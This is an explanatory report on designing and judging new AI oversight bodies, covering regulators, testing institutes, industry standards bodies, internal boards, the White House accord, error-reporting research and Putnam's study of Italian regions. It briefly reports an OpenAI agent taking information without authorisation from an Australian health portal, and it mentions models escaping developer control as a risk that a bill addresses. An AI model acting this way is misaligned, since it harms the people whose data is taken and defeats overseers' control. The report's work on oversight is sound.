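# What makes a new AI oversight body work

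## AI oversight bodies and the terms needed to judge them

An AI oversight body is an organisation or committee whose job is to check an AI developer's safety decisions. It may be outside the company, like a regulator, or inside it, like a board committee. The bodies that get the most attention oversee frontier developers. These are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

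Most of these bodies are young, and some exist only on paper. In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) expected governments to need a number of new AI institutions. She argued for designing them carefully because an institution is hard to change once it is running, so its first design limits how it can be used later.

Pressure to create AI oversight bodies grew in 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) took information without authorisation from an Australian health department portal, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Some AI companies in the United States asked for rules themselves. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress mandate risk assessments and independent audits,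 and that the government have authority to block training runs and releases. He had first appealed for oversight in September, and there were no new laws in the eleven weeks between, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story.

### Regulators, institutes and industry bodies

An external regulator is a public authority with legal powers over developers. One example is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict it or take it off the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

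Australia's regulator is an announcement. The government said on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for one, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, lists six duties that frontier developers would carry. They would have to

- keep security controls in place through development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
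- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond when standards and rules change.

The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", but nobody has yet stated their size. A separate body, the Australian AI Safety Institute, would assess the models from inside the industry department, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The regulator has no powers until a law passes, and the November announcement came without a draft law, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies count as frontier developers. According to an earlier Information Age report, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, legislation for the wider set of AI standards was expected to reach parliament in early 2027.

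The United States has no federal regulator of this kind. According to Tam's *United States*, the federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, while some states have passed laws: California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Several federal bills are in circulation, including one that Anthropic drafted and shared with members of Congress. It would give the Department of Commerce real but narrow power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.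 The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

A public testing institute examines AI models for a government but cannot give developers orders. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are existing examples, and both need developers' agreement to test their models. The British institute is close to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts developers' existing partnerships with CAISI among the building blocks of a future federal system. The Australian institute has a similar remit, which Ayres and Charlton describe in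 *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* as evaluating emerging capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action. Under the November plan, it would work alongside a regulator that can punish developers for refusing evaluation, which neither of the other two institutes has.

An industry body is an organisation through which companies set rules for themselves. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have one, the Frontier Model Forum, and the first three now plan another with more reach. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later,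 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same report by 李, gives the fullest list of the Authority's intended jobs: to support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources for the job. They expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first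 round of assessments.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is backed by securities law, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. It adds that, as of late September, nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Without a statute, the Authority could bind only companies that agree to be bound. Some competitors also dislike the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise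 of safety.

### Oversight inside the company

An internal safety board is a committee of a company's board, or a standing group within the company, that reviews safety decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a related but unusual body that advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. It can also appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October. These bodies get their authority from the company's own charter and from company law. The Trust's power to change who sits on the board works more slowly than a veto over a particular release.

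Internal audit is a company unit, separate from management, that tests the company's controls and reports to the board. It normally has no power to stop anything. Its strength is that it can tell directors things management has not told them. Banks and large public companies have long had such units to check their accounts and legal compliance. Auditing whether a developer's safeguards on its models work is much newer, and six companies promised such audits in the White House accord of September 2026.

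An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. An ordinary external tester receives a finished model for some days or weeks, while an embedded evaluator can watch training, read internal messages and question the engineers. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI asked in October for independent experts inside the leading companies who would report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report kept the idea and suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes. The committee's recommendations do not change the law, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes. Amodei's November proposals to Congress also include embedded evaluators. Neither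 Australian law nor US federal law currently requires developers to admit them.

### The White House accord

The accord followed a White House meeting with the large AI companies in August, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described as a bid to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

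1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things from outside;
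4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the fixes happen.

Management carries out the internal controls itself, so only the other three layers are oversight in the strict sense. These three layers correspond roughly to internal audit, an outside evaluator (embedded or not) and an internal safety board.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine reported that it creates no regulatory requirement. The National Law Review notes that it also lacks penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, qualifications for the auditors, any duty to publish what they find, and any rule for what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law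 over time.

### Trust, capture and independence

The words people use to explain why an oversight body succeeds or fails are harder to define than the bodies themselves. Several of them sound like compliments, so they are easy to use without meaning much.

Trust here means relational trust, the belief among people who depend on each other at work that the others are respectful, competent, honest and considerate. An engineer relies on it when she gives the safety team an embarrassing test result and expects a fair reading. Cooperation is the behavior of doing one's part in a joint task even when nobody is forcing it, as when a product team delays a demonstration so that evaluators can finish. The two often occur together, but people also cooperate out of fear or because someone pays them to.

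Speaking up is telling colleagues, superiors or overseers about a problem without expecting punishment for it. For example, a junior researcher speaks up when he tells the head of research that the team ran the decisive safety test on the wrong version of the model. Safety culture is the broader set of shared practices and beliefs that decide how an organisation treats risk in daily work, such as whether staff stop a training run when they find an unexplained entry in the logs. Prior norms are the habits of trust, cooperation and open disagreement that an organisation has before a new oversight body starts.

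Capture means that an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, as when an inspector softens her findings because she hopes for a job at the company. In the AI debate, the word often has a narrower meaning. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its fixed costs and startups could not. His complaint is about who writes the rules and who can afford to comply, and it could be right even if every inspector were honest. Symbolic compliance is a different failure, in which a company adopts the form of oversight without changing its decisions, for example by briefing its safety committee the week after each launch.

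Formal independence is the protection from outside influence that a body's statute or charter gives it, such as a rule that no minister may dismiss the head of a regulator before her term ends. Actual independence is the degree to which the body in practice decides without direction from government or AI companies. The regulator would have little actual independence if its head consulted the minister before every ruling. A testing institute inside a ministry has weak formal protection, but its scientists may still publish whatever they find because no minister has tried to stop them.

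### Why the same charter can give different results

Even a safety board whose charter lets it see any document and delay any release depends on five steps, together called the oversight chain: someone notices a hazard, someone reports it, the overseers understand it, they rule on it, and the company obeys. The charter mainly covers the last two steps, and the first three depend on people who may never have read it.

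Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the second company has the same board, but its staff avoid speaking up and explain things badly, each of the first three steps might succeed only six times in ten. The chain would then succeed with probability 0.6³ × 0.9², or about 17%. Even if the second company's board always ruled correctly and the company always complied, the probability would rise only to about 22%.

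The steps can affect one another. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, may produce reports that goodwill did not, which is part of the hope behind Australia's plan for mandatory notification. Staff may also report more once they see that the company obeys rulings. If these effects are strong, good legal powers can make up for an organisation's bad habits, and the founder of a new body should concentrate on the statute. If they are weak, she should look first at the organisation she is about to oversee.

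The claim that a new body succeeds where trust and cooperation already existed is plausible, but people can easily believe it for bad reasons. An organisation with good prior norms may also have more money, better managers or less commercial pressure, and any of these could produce both the trust and the later success. People may remember a workplace as trusting because the reform went well. Friendly relations between the overseer and the overseen can also turn into capture, so that everyone reports excellent cooperation while hazards go unchecked. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing bodies with similar powers in organisations with different norms, using measures of those norms from before the bodies began work.

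## Deciding what counts as functioning and how to measure it

Comparing oversight bodies requires a definition of success, and people who argue about these bodies often have different definitions in mind. A minister may think a new regulator works because it opened on time with a full staff. An engineer at an AI company may think it works because it made her team postpone a release. Most of the public would want to know whether AI has become less likely to hurt them.

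Each of these people is using a different standard. By the existence standard, a body succeeds if it has members, a budget and meetings. By the decision standard, it succeeds if the developer acts differently because of it, for instance by rerunning a test or delaying a launch. By the harm standard, it succeeds if there is less harm than there would have been without it.

The harm standard is the one that matters in the end, but it is very hard to apply because the worst harms these bodies exist to prevent are rare or have never happened. Suppose an unsupervised developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and an effective body would cut this to 5%. The chance of five years without an accident would then be 59% with a useless body and 77% with an effective one. Someone who started with even odds on whether the body was effective should, after five years without an accident,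 put the probability at only about 57%.

During those years, the developer also trains more capable models, competitors catch up, and researchers find better safeguards. Accidents could become more frequent under a good oversight body because the models became more dangerous, or less frequent under a bad one because the safeguards improved.

By contrast, anyone can check in an afternoon whether a body meets the existence standard, but a body can meet it in full and have no effect.

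### Form without function

Governments have a long record of creating institutions that look right but do little. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) examines why some states gain so little from decades of administrative reform. It describes a 1996 survey of rural Indian schools that found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme with bigger budgets, better buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose, and many people considered the programme a major success. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%.

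The same paper gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where a foreign assistance mission provided a modern courthouse that cost millions of dollars. Officials used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Mozambique is a closer parallel to judging an oversight body, because donors graded its public finance system both on paper and in practice. The country averaged a B on the indicators for laws and formal systems and a C on those for what officials actually did. Ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

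Pritchett and colleagues use the term isomorphic mimicry for this practice of copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the lack of function. *Looking like a state*, a later book chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, summarizes it as "looks like" substituting for "does". The imitation can last because the people who pay for reform reward it. In a passage in Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, the three researchers point out that donors find it more attractive to measure success by money spent and reforms under way. Likewise, a government that announces an AI institute gets credit that day, but it may wait years for credit for a decision the institute changed.

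They also warn that funders often give new organisations tasks far beyond their capacity. When a body that is trying to do real work fails at these tasks, it loses the support it needed to learn. So it would be a mistake to judge a six-month-old regulator a failure because it hasn't reviewed every frontier model. A fairer test is whether it has changed one or two decisions within its reach.

The three authors chose cases they knew well, so the cases show that form can spread without function, but not how often it does. They also accept that copying is fine where a problem has one technical solution, as with vaccines. This may be true of some parts of AI oversight. A regulator can probably copy another country's incident-reporting form, but it would have more trouble copying the judgement that a particular model is safe to release.

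### How symbolic compliance happens without anyone lying

Organisations can comply symbolically even when their managers are not cynical. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, from its daily work. They argue that organisations adopt many structures because courts, investors, governments and professions expect them. An organisation with the expected structures gains money and legitimacy whether or not those structures help it do its work.

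An organization's formal structure sometimes gets in the way of its work. A general rule may fit a particular case badly, or two required committees may claim the same decision. Enforcing the structure strictly would expose these conflicts, and abolishing it would lose the organization outside support. So managers keep the structure and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Its signs include vague goals, missing data on results, and ceremonial inspections.

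Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders have trouble judging the output, and they list research and development units among their examples. The safety work of a frontier developer fits this description well. A customer can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether the safety team looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and differ a lot in practice. If they are right, all six signatories of the White House accord could set up its four layers of control and still end up with very different oversight.

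Their theory poses a problem for the claim that trust makes oversight work. Confidence and good faith hold a decoupled organisation together, as people avoid embarrassing questions, overlook anomalies and help one another save face. A warm relationship between a safety board and management could therefore keep a useless board in place. Relational trust should have the opposite effect, because it includes a belief in the other side's honesty and competence, which should make hard questions easier to ask. But the two kinds of trust would look much the same to a visitor at a board meeting. Meyer and Rowan supported their theory with examples but did not measure how common decoupling is.

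### Scoring what developers promise

The most detailed measurement of form for AI companies scores their safety frameworks, the public documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies for SaferAI in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it handled in an exemplary way. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

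Their governance scores are the most relevant to oversight bodies because they cover who decides, who can challenge decisions, who audits and how staff can raise concerns. The median was 20%. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, followed by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Meta scored 15%, Google DeepMind 12% and Cohere 7%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less on having a board risk committee. OpenAI scored 90% on that criterion for its Safety and Security Committee, which can review management's decisions and require reports, although only the board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic also scored 90% on speaking up, for promising anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, among other things.

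A company that adopted the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median. No other part of the assessment has as large a gap. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while the analysis of AI risks may need methods that are still in development. That is encouraging, but it also means that a company could gain more points in governance than in any other area by copying text from its competitors.

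These scores are good evidence about commitments. Graders can see whether a company has promised an audit and how firmly, and they gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They can also compare versions to see whether a promise has weakened. A written promise also gives other people something to hold the company to. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

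Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are poor evidence of how companies behave. They graded whether a company describes a process, and a company can describe a process that is badly designed or that nobody follows. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Conversely, a company that is careful but documents little gets a low score.

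The ranking also depends on what the graders read. In this assessment, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which covers many safety practices besides the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic replaced the graded version of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on internal audit, but they have since signed the White House accord, which commits them to having an internal team check their controls. If they write this promise into their frameworks, their scores should go up even if those teams haven't yet found any problems.

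### The oversight chain as a calculation

The decision standard is more demanding than a document score and easier to apply than the harm standard. To use it, a judge has to know where decisions fail to change. Giving each of the five steps in the oversight chain its own probability can show this.

Take a fictional developer with these invented values. Someone notices a hazard with probability 0.9 and reports it with probability 0.5. The overseers understand the report with probability 0.8 and rule correctly with probability 0.9, and the company obeys with probability 0.5. The chain then gives

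0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

so that about one hazard in six gets corrected, even though three of the five steps work well. Raising reporting from 0.5 to 0.9 brings the total to 0.29. Raising obedience to 0.9 as well brings it to 0.52.

Other improvements would achieve much less. If the founder recruited members so distinguished that the body always ruled correctly, but changed nothing else, the total would rise only from 0.16 to 0.18. Announcements of new bodies tend to focus on who the members are, but in this example better membership is close to the least useful improvement.

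The multiplication is valid as long as each number is the chance that a step succeeds when all the earlier steps have succeeded. The model fails when someone changes one number and assumes that the others will stay the same. Staff stop reporting to a body that the company ignores, because reporting takes effort, loses them goodwill and changes nothing. Suppose that staff report hazards exactly as often as they see the company obey rulings. Raising obedience from 0.5 to 0.9 would then raise reporting too, and the total would reach 0.52 instead of the 0.29 that the simple model predicts. If obedience fell to 0.25, the total would drop to about 0.04, half of the simple model's prediction.

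Stronger powers could also discourage reports. An engineer who knows that the company always obeys the oversight body may hesitate to report a problem that could end her project. Nobody has measured these effects at AI developers, so the body's founder has to guess whether stronger powers will bring more reports or fewer.

The chain also leaves out severity and false alarms. It counts every hazard equally, so a body that fixes nine trivial faults and misses a catastrophic one appears to do well. A board that blocked every release would never miss a dangerous one, but the company would soon stop listening to it.

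### Why a rise in reports can be good news

The chain is hard to quantify because nobody has a list of the hazards that went unnoticed or unreported. A famous hospital study shows that counting reports, the obvious substitute, can be badly misleading.

Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisations, expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, explains how she tested this in eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately filled in a survey about their unit and its nurse manager. The investigators found from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit.

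The better-led units had more errors on record. The correlation between a unit's recorded error rate and its staff's rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of units matched exactly. Edmondson argued that the recorded rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness to report may matter more.

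She had some evidence for this. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Good coaching also correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but at 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that the investigators also found in the charts. That is roughly what you would expect if the better-led units reported a larger share of their errors, however many they made. A nurse in one of the punitive units said she had been made to feel like a misbehaving two-year-old after a mistake, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

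Eight units is a small sample, and only 55% of the staff returned the survey. The survey's measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with error rates, 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were discovered.

Later studies do not always agree. In the systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, four of six studies of medication errors linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery et al., 2025) cites a study of radiation oncology in which professions that felt less safe speaking up used the reporting system more than physicians did. Perhaps people who cannot raise a problem in conversation file a report instead.

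If reports to a developer's safety board triple in a year, someone judging the board learns very little from the increase. Staff may have become more open, the models may have become more dangerous, or people may have given up on talking to their managers. The person judging needs a second source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. For example, auditors could search a sample of training logs for hazards and then check which ones staff had already reported. If the auditors found 20 hazards and staff had reported 8 of them, staff would be reporting about 40% of hazards of that type.

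### Indicators a judge can collect

Measuring performance takes more than one indicator. Robert Putnam, for example, combined several to rate Italy's regional governments. The indicators below are a reasonable start for an AI oversight body. All of them can be manipulated, so the last column is as important as the first.

| Indicator | What it helps to judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a review | Ruling and obedience | A developer can propose an inflated plan and then appear to give way |
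| Time from incident to notification | Noticing and reporting | The company can start the clock late |
| Recommendations carried out | Obedience | The body can raise its score by asking for easy things |
| Share of hazards found by auditors that staff had already reported | Reporting | Auditors find only the hazards they know how to look for |
| Share of major releases that the body reviewed before the final decision | Whether rulings come in time to matter | An early review can still be shallow |

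To count changed decisions, the body needs the developer's plan in writing before the review starts. Otherwise the developer can claim afterwards that it had always meant to delay the launch, and nobody can disprove it. An unchanged plan doesn't necessarily mean the body failed, since a developer that expects tough questions may fix problems in advance. Whoever evaluates the body should therefore read a few cases in full as well as counting changed decisions.

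For notification, she should record when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the overseer. In the Australian health portal case, at least 75 days passed between the intrusion by OpenAI's agent and the company's notice to the government. If the company found out late, its monitoring was weak. If it found out in June and waited, the problem was its willingness to tell, which better monitoring would not have fixed.

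Someone other than the managers who had to act on the recommendations should count how many were carried out. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, which reviews the company's content decisions, tracks what happens to its own recommendations. It helps to list the most demanding recommendations separately, because a company that accepts forty changes of wording and refuses the only recommended delay has an acceptance rate of 98%.

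The founder should collect the first set of figures before the body opens. She could find out who raised concerns about the developer's last five major releases, how long those concerns took to reach someone with authority, and what changed as a result. Old emails and test records will give an incomplete answer, but she shouldn't wait, because people will remember those releases differently once the body has started work.

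## Whether civic trust predicted the success of Italy's new regional governments

In 1970 Italy introduced elected regional governments with a common legal structure in places as different as Milan and rural Calabria. This came close to the comparison needed to test whether prior norms affect how well a new institution works. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, and his colleagues spent two decades studying which of the governments worked.

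*Making Democracy Work* (Putnam, Leonardi and Nanetti, 1994) concluded that Italy's new regional governments succeeded where citizens already had habits of cooperation and public involvement. The book is the best-known evidence for the claim that trust has to exist before a new institution can succeed. A later reanalysis of the same data supports a narrower claim.

### Measuring government and civic life

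Putnam and colleagues scored each regional government on twelve indicators for 1978 to 1985, ranging from whether it passed its budget on time to how much day care it provided. Regions that did badly on one indicator usually did badly on others, and the scores broadly matched how satisfied citizens were. A late budget or a missing nursery lowers a region's score even if its statute is good, so the scores avoid some of the problems with grading institutions on paper.

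They then measured what they called civic community. By this they meant a place where people take part in public affairs as equals, and expect each other to cooperate and obey the law. Their index combined four measures:

- **Preference voting, 1953 to 1979.** In a national election, an Italian voter chose a party and could also name one of its candidates. Where politicians traded jobs and licences for votes, the named vote was the voter's side of the bargain, so a high rate suggests patronage. It ranged from 17% in Emilia-Romagna and Lombardia to 50% in Campania and Calabria.
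- **Turnout in five national referendums, 1974 to 1987.** Nobody gets a job for voting on divorce or nuclear power, so the people who turn out presumably care about the issue. Average turnout was 89% in Emilia-Romagna and 60% in Calabria.
- **Newspaper readership in 1975.** Someone read a daily paper in 80% of households in Liguria and 35% in Molise.
- **Sports and cultural associations in 1981.** Valle d'Aosta had one sports club for every 377 residents, and Puglia had one for every 1,847.

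Almost without exception, more civic regions had better governments. Richer regions also had better governments, but this relationship disappeared once Putnam and colleagues took the civic index into account. Campania, for example, was more developed than Molise or Basilicata but had a less effective government than either. Lombardia was richer than Umbria in the early 1970s, but its government performed distinctly worse. Public money could not explain the results either, because the central government gave more to poorer regions, and many of the poorest could not spend what they had.

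The researchers also checked whether political conflict made government worse, and found that it did not. Piedmont had plenty of conflict and a successful government, while Basilicata's politics were consensual and its government performed below average. The difference was in how politicians handled conflict. In the most civic region, only 19% of regional councillors agreed that compromising with opponents was dangerous because it usually betrays one's own side. In the least civic region, more than twice that share agreed. So if a founder sees people arguing in an organisation, that doesn't mean its norms are bad.

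Ten years before the book, much the same team attributed differences in the governments' performance to economic and social development, a participant and sociable political culture, and social stability (Putnam, Leonardi and colleagues, 1983, *Explaining Institutional Success*). Together, these three factors accounted for more than four-fifths of the variation. In the book, stability no longer helped explain performance after a fuller analysis, and development no longer did once the civic index was included.

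Italy had only twenty regions, and the northern ones were richer, more civic and better governed. With so few cases and such closely related causes, a modest difference in measurement can change whether wealth or civic trust appears to explain good government.

The dates are also a problem. Only the preference votes go back well before 1970, so good regional government may have encouraged people to join clubs and vote in referendums. But Putnam and colleagues had evidence that the regional differences were older. For example, the regions that were most civic in the 1970s had also voted most heavily against keeping the monarchy in 1946. Governments only a few years old are therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, although they may have strengthened it.

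### Why football clubs might improve a government

The book's sixth chapter, *Social Capital and Institutional Success*, sets out the proposed mechanism. It starts with an example from the philosopher David Hume, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and another's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests.

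An outside authority could force people to keep their promises, but enforcement is expensive and someone has to make sure the authority is honest. Putnam and colleagues argue that communities do better if they already have social capital, meaning the trust, norms and networks that help people act together. People who meet in several settings hear about each other's conduct, and anyone who cheats in one setting risks losing the benefits of the others. When others return their favours, people become more willing to do favours without an immediate return. They can also model new joint efforts on earlier ones, as Italian cooperatives did with the older mutual aid societies.

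In a rotating credit association, twenty members might each pay in a dollar a month, and each month a different member takes the twenty dollars. Whoever gets the money first could then stop paying. These associations still flourish in many countries without a court to enforce the payments, because organisers choose members with good reputations and people may refuse to deal with a defaulter again.

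Ties between equals matter most in this theory. Ties between a patron and his clients don't help much, however many there are, because subordinates withhold information to protect themselves and rarely dare to punish a superior. In the 1970s and 1980s, the average councillor in Puglia or Basilicata got eight to ten requests a day for jobs and other favours, compared with about one a day in Emilia-Romagna. People in Puglia often contacted their politicians, but to ask for help rather than to hold them to account.

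Social capital could improve government by helping citizens voice their demands or by helping officials work together, a distinction Tavits draws in *Making democracy work more*. Someone founding an oversight body needs to know which matters more. The Italian index can't settle this because all four of its measures describe citizens rather than officials. Studies inside organisations, such as the one of Chicago schools, come closer to testing whether social capital helps officials work together.

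### Objections to the history and the correlations

Putnam and colleagues traced the regional differences to around 1100, when self-governing city republics were growing in the north and a Norman kingdom ruled the south. Tarrow (1996), in *Making Social Science Work Across Space and Time*, objected that a study of how one administrative reform took root had turned into a far more ambitious project.

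The political scientist Frederick Solt reviews the historical objections in his reanalysis, *Civics or Structure* (2004). He reports that critics including Tarrow and Filippo Sabetti found the history selective and inaccurate, since some southern regions had long traditions of cooperation, such as sheep-grazing associations. Hendrik Spruyt described northern city-states full of distrust, where neighbourhoods kept their own armed forces and people in many towns gathered in the main square to throw rocks at each other.

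If these critics are right about the Middle Ages, the modern correlation could still be real, but it is harder to argue that the norms came before the institutions. Sabetti described how large landowners dominated the southern countryside after Italy's unification in 1860, under laws that favoured them and left ordinary people no legal defence. Peasants had good reason to distrust public authority, so bad institutions may have caused some of the distrust that Putnam and colleagues later used to explain why institutions there worked badly.

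Ellis Goldberg's statistical objection is more damaging. Northern and southern Italy differ so much that almost anything more common in the north will correlate with good government across the whole country. In a hypothetical example, three northern regions have civic scores of 8, 9 and 10 and performance scores of 10, 9 and 8, while three southern regions have civic scores of 1, 2 and 3 and performance scores of 3, 2 and 1. Within each half, more civic regions have worse governments, yet across all six regions the correlation between civic life and performance is 0.90.

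The remedy is to check whether the relationship holds within the north and within the south. Putnam and colleagues had themselves rejected wealth as a full explanation because it could not account for differences within each half of the country, which they believed the civic index could explain.

### Solt's reanalysis

Solt applied this test to Putnam's original data, which Putnam had shared with him. He first checked whether the four measures reflect the same thing. The table gives each measure's factor loading, which shows how closely it follows what the four have in common. A loading near 1 or −1 means the measure follows it very closely, and a loading near 0 means it hardly follows it at all. Preference voting and scarcity of associations should have negative loadings, because a high figure on either is supposed to mean a less civic region.

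| Measure | All 20 regions | 12 northern and central regions | 8 southern regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference voting | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.72 |
| Referendum turnout | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Newspaper readership | 0.89 | −0.26 | 0.58 |
| Scarcity of associations | −0.89 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

The measures in the index appear to fit together very well across all twenty regions, but not within the north. There, regions with more newspaper readers and associations tended to have less of the political participation that Putnam and colleagues valued, the opposite of what the index assumes. In the south, the measures are related in the expected direction, but only the two political ones are statistically significant. In both halves of the country, newspaper readership had almost no correlation with the scarcity of associations.

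Solt therefore combined referendum turnout with low use of preference voting into an index of political participation outside patronage. He then tested whether this index, newspaper readership and associations each predicted government performance when he included all three in the same model. The coefficients below show how much the performance score changed with a one-unit rise in each, with standard errors in brackets.

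| Predictor of performance | All 20 regions | 12 northern and central regions | 8 southern regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation outside patronage | 0.84 (0.17) | 0.82 (0.40) | 1.16 (0.35) |
| Newspaper readership | −0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.01) |
| Scarcity of associations | −0.26 (0.14) | −0.22 (0.41) | −0.32 (0.16) |

Participation not based on patronage predicted better government across Italy and within the north and the south separately. Newspaper readership did not help predict it in any of the three tests. Associations had a significant effect across all twenty regions, but not within the north or within the south. Valle d'Aosta, for example, had the most sports clubs per resident in Italy but the worst-performing government in the north.

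The evidence for participation is strongest in the full set of regions. Solt used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction, and the northern result would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test. His results also do not prove that associations are useless. The coefficient for associations has the expected sign in all three columns. In the south it is slightly larger than in the country as a whole, and it narrowly misses significance with only eight regions. Probably the most anyone can say is that the Italian data give little reason to credit associations once political participation is controlled for.

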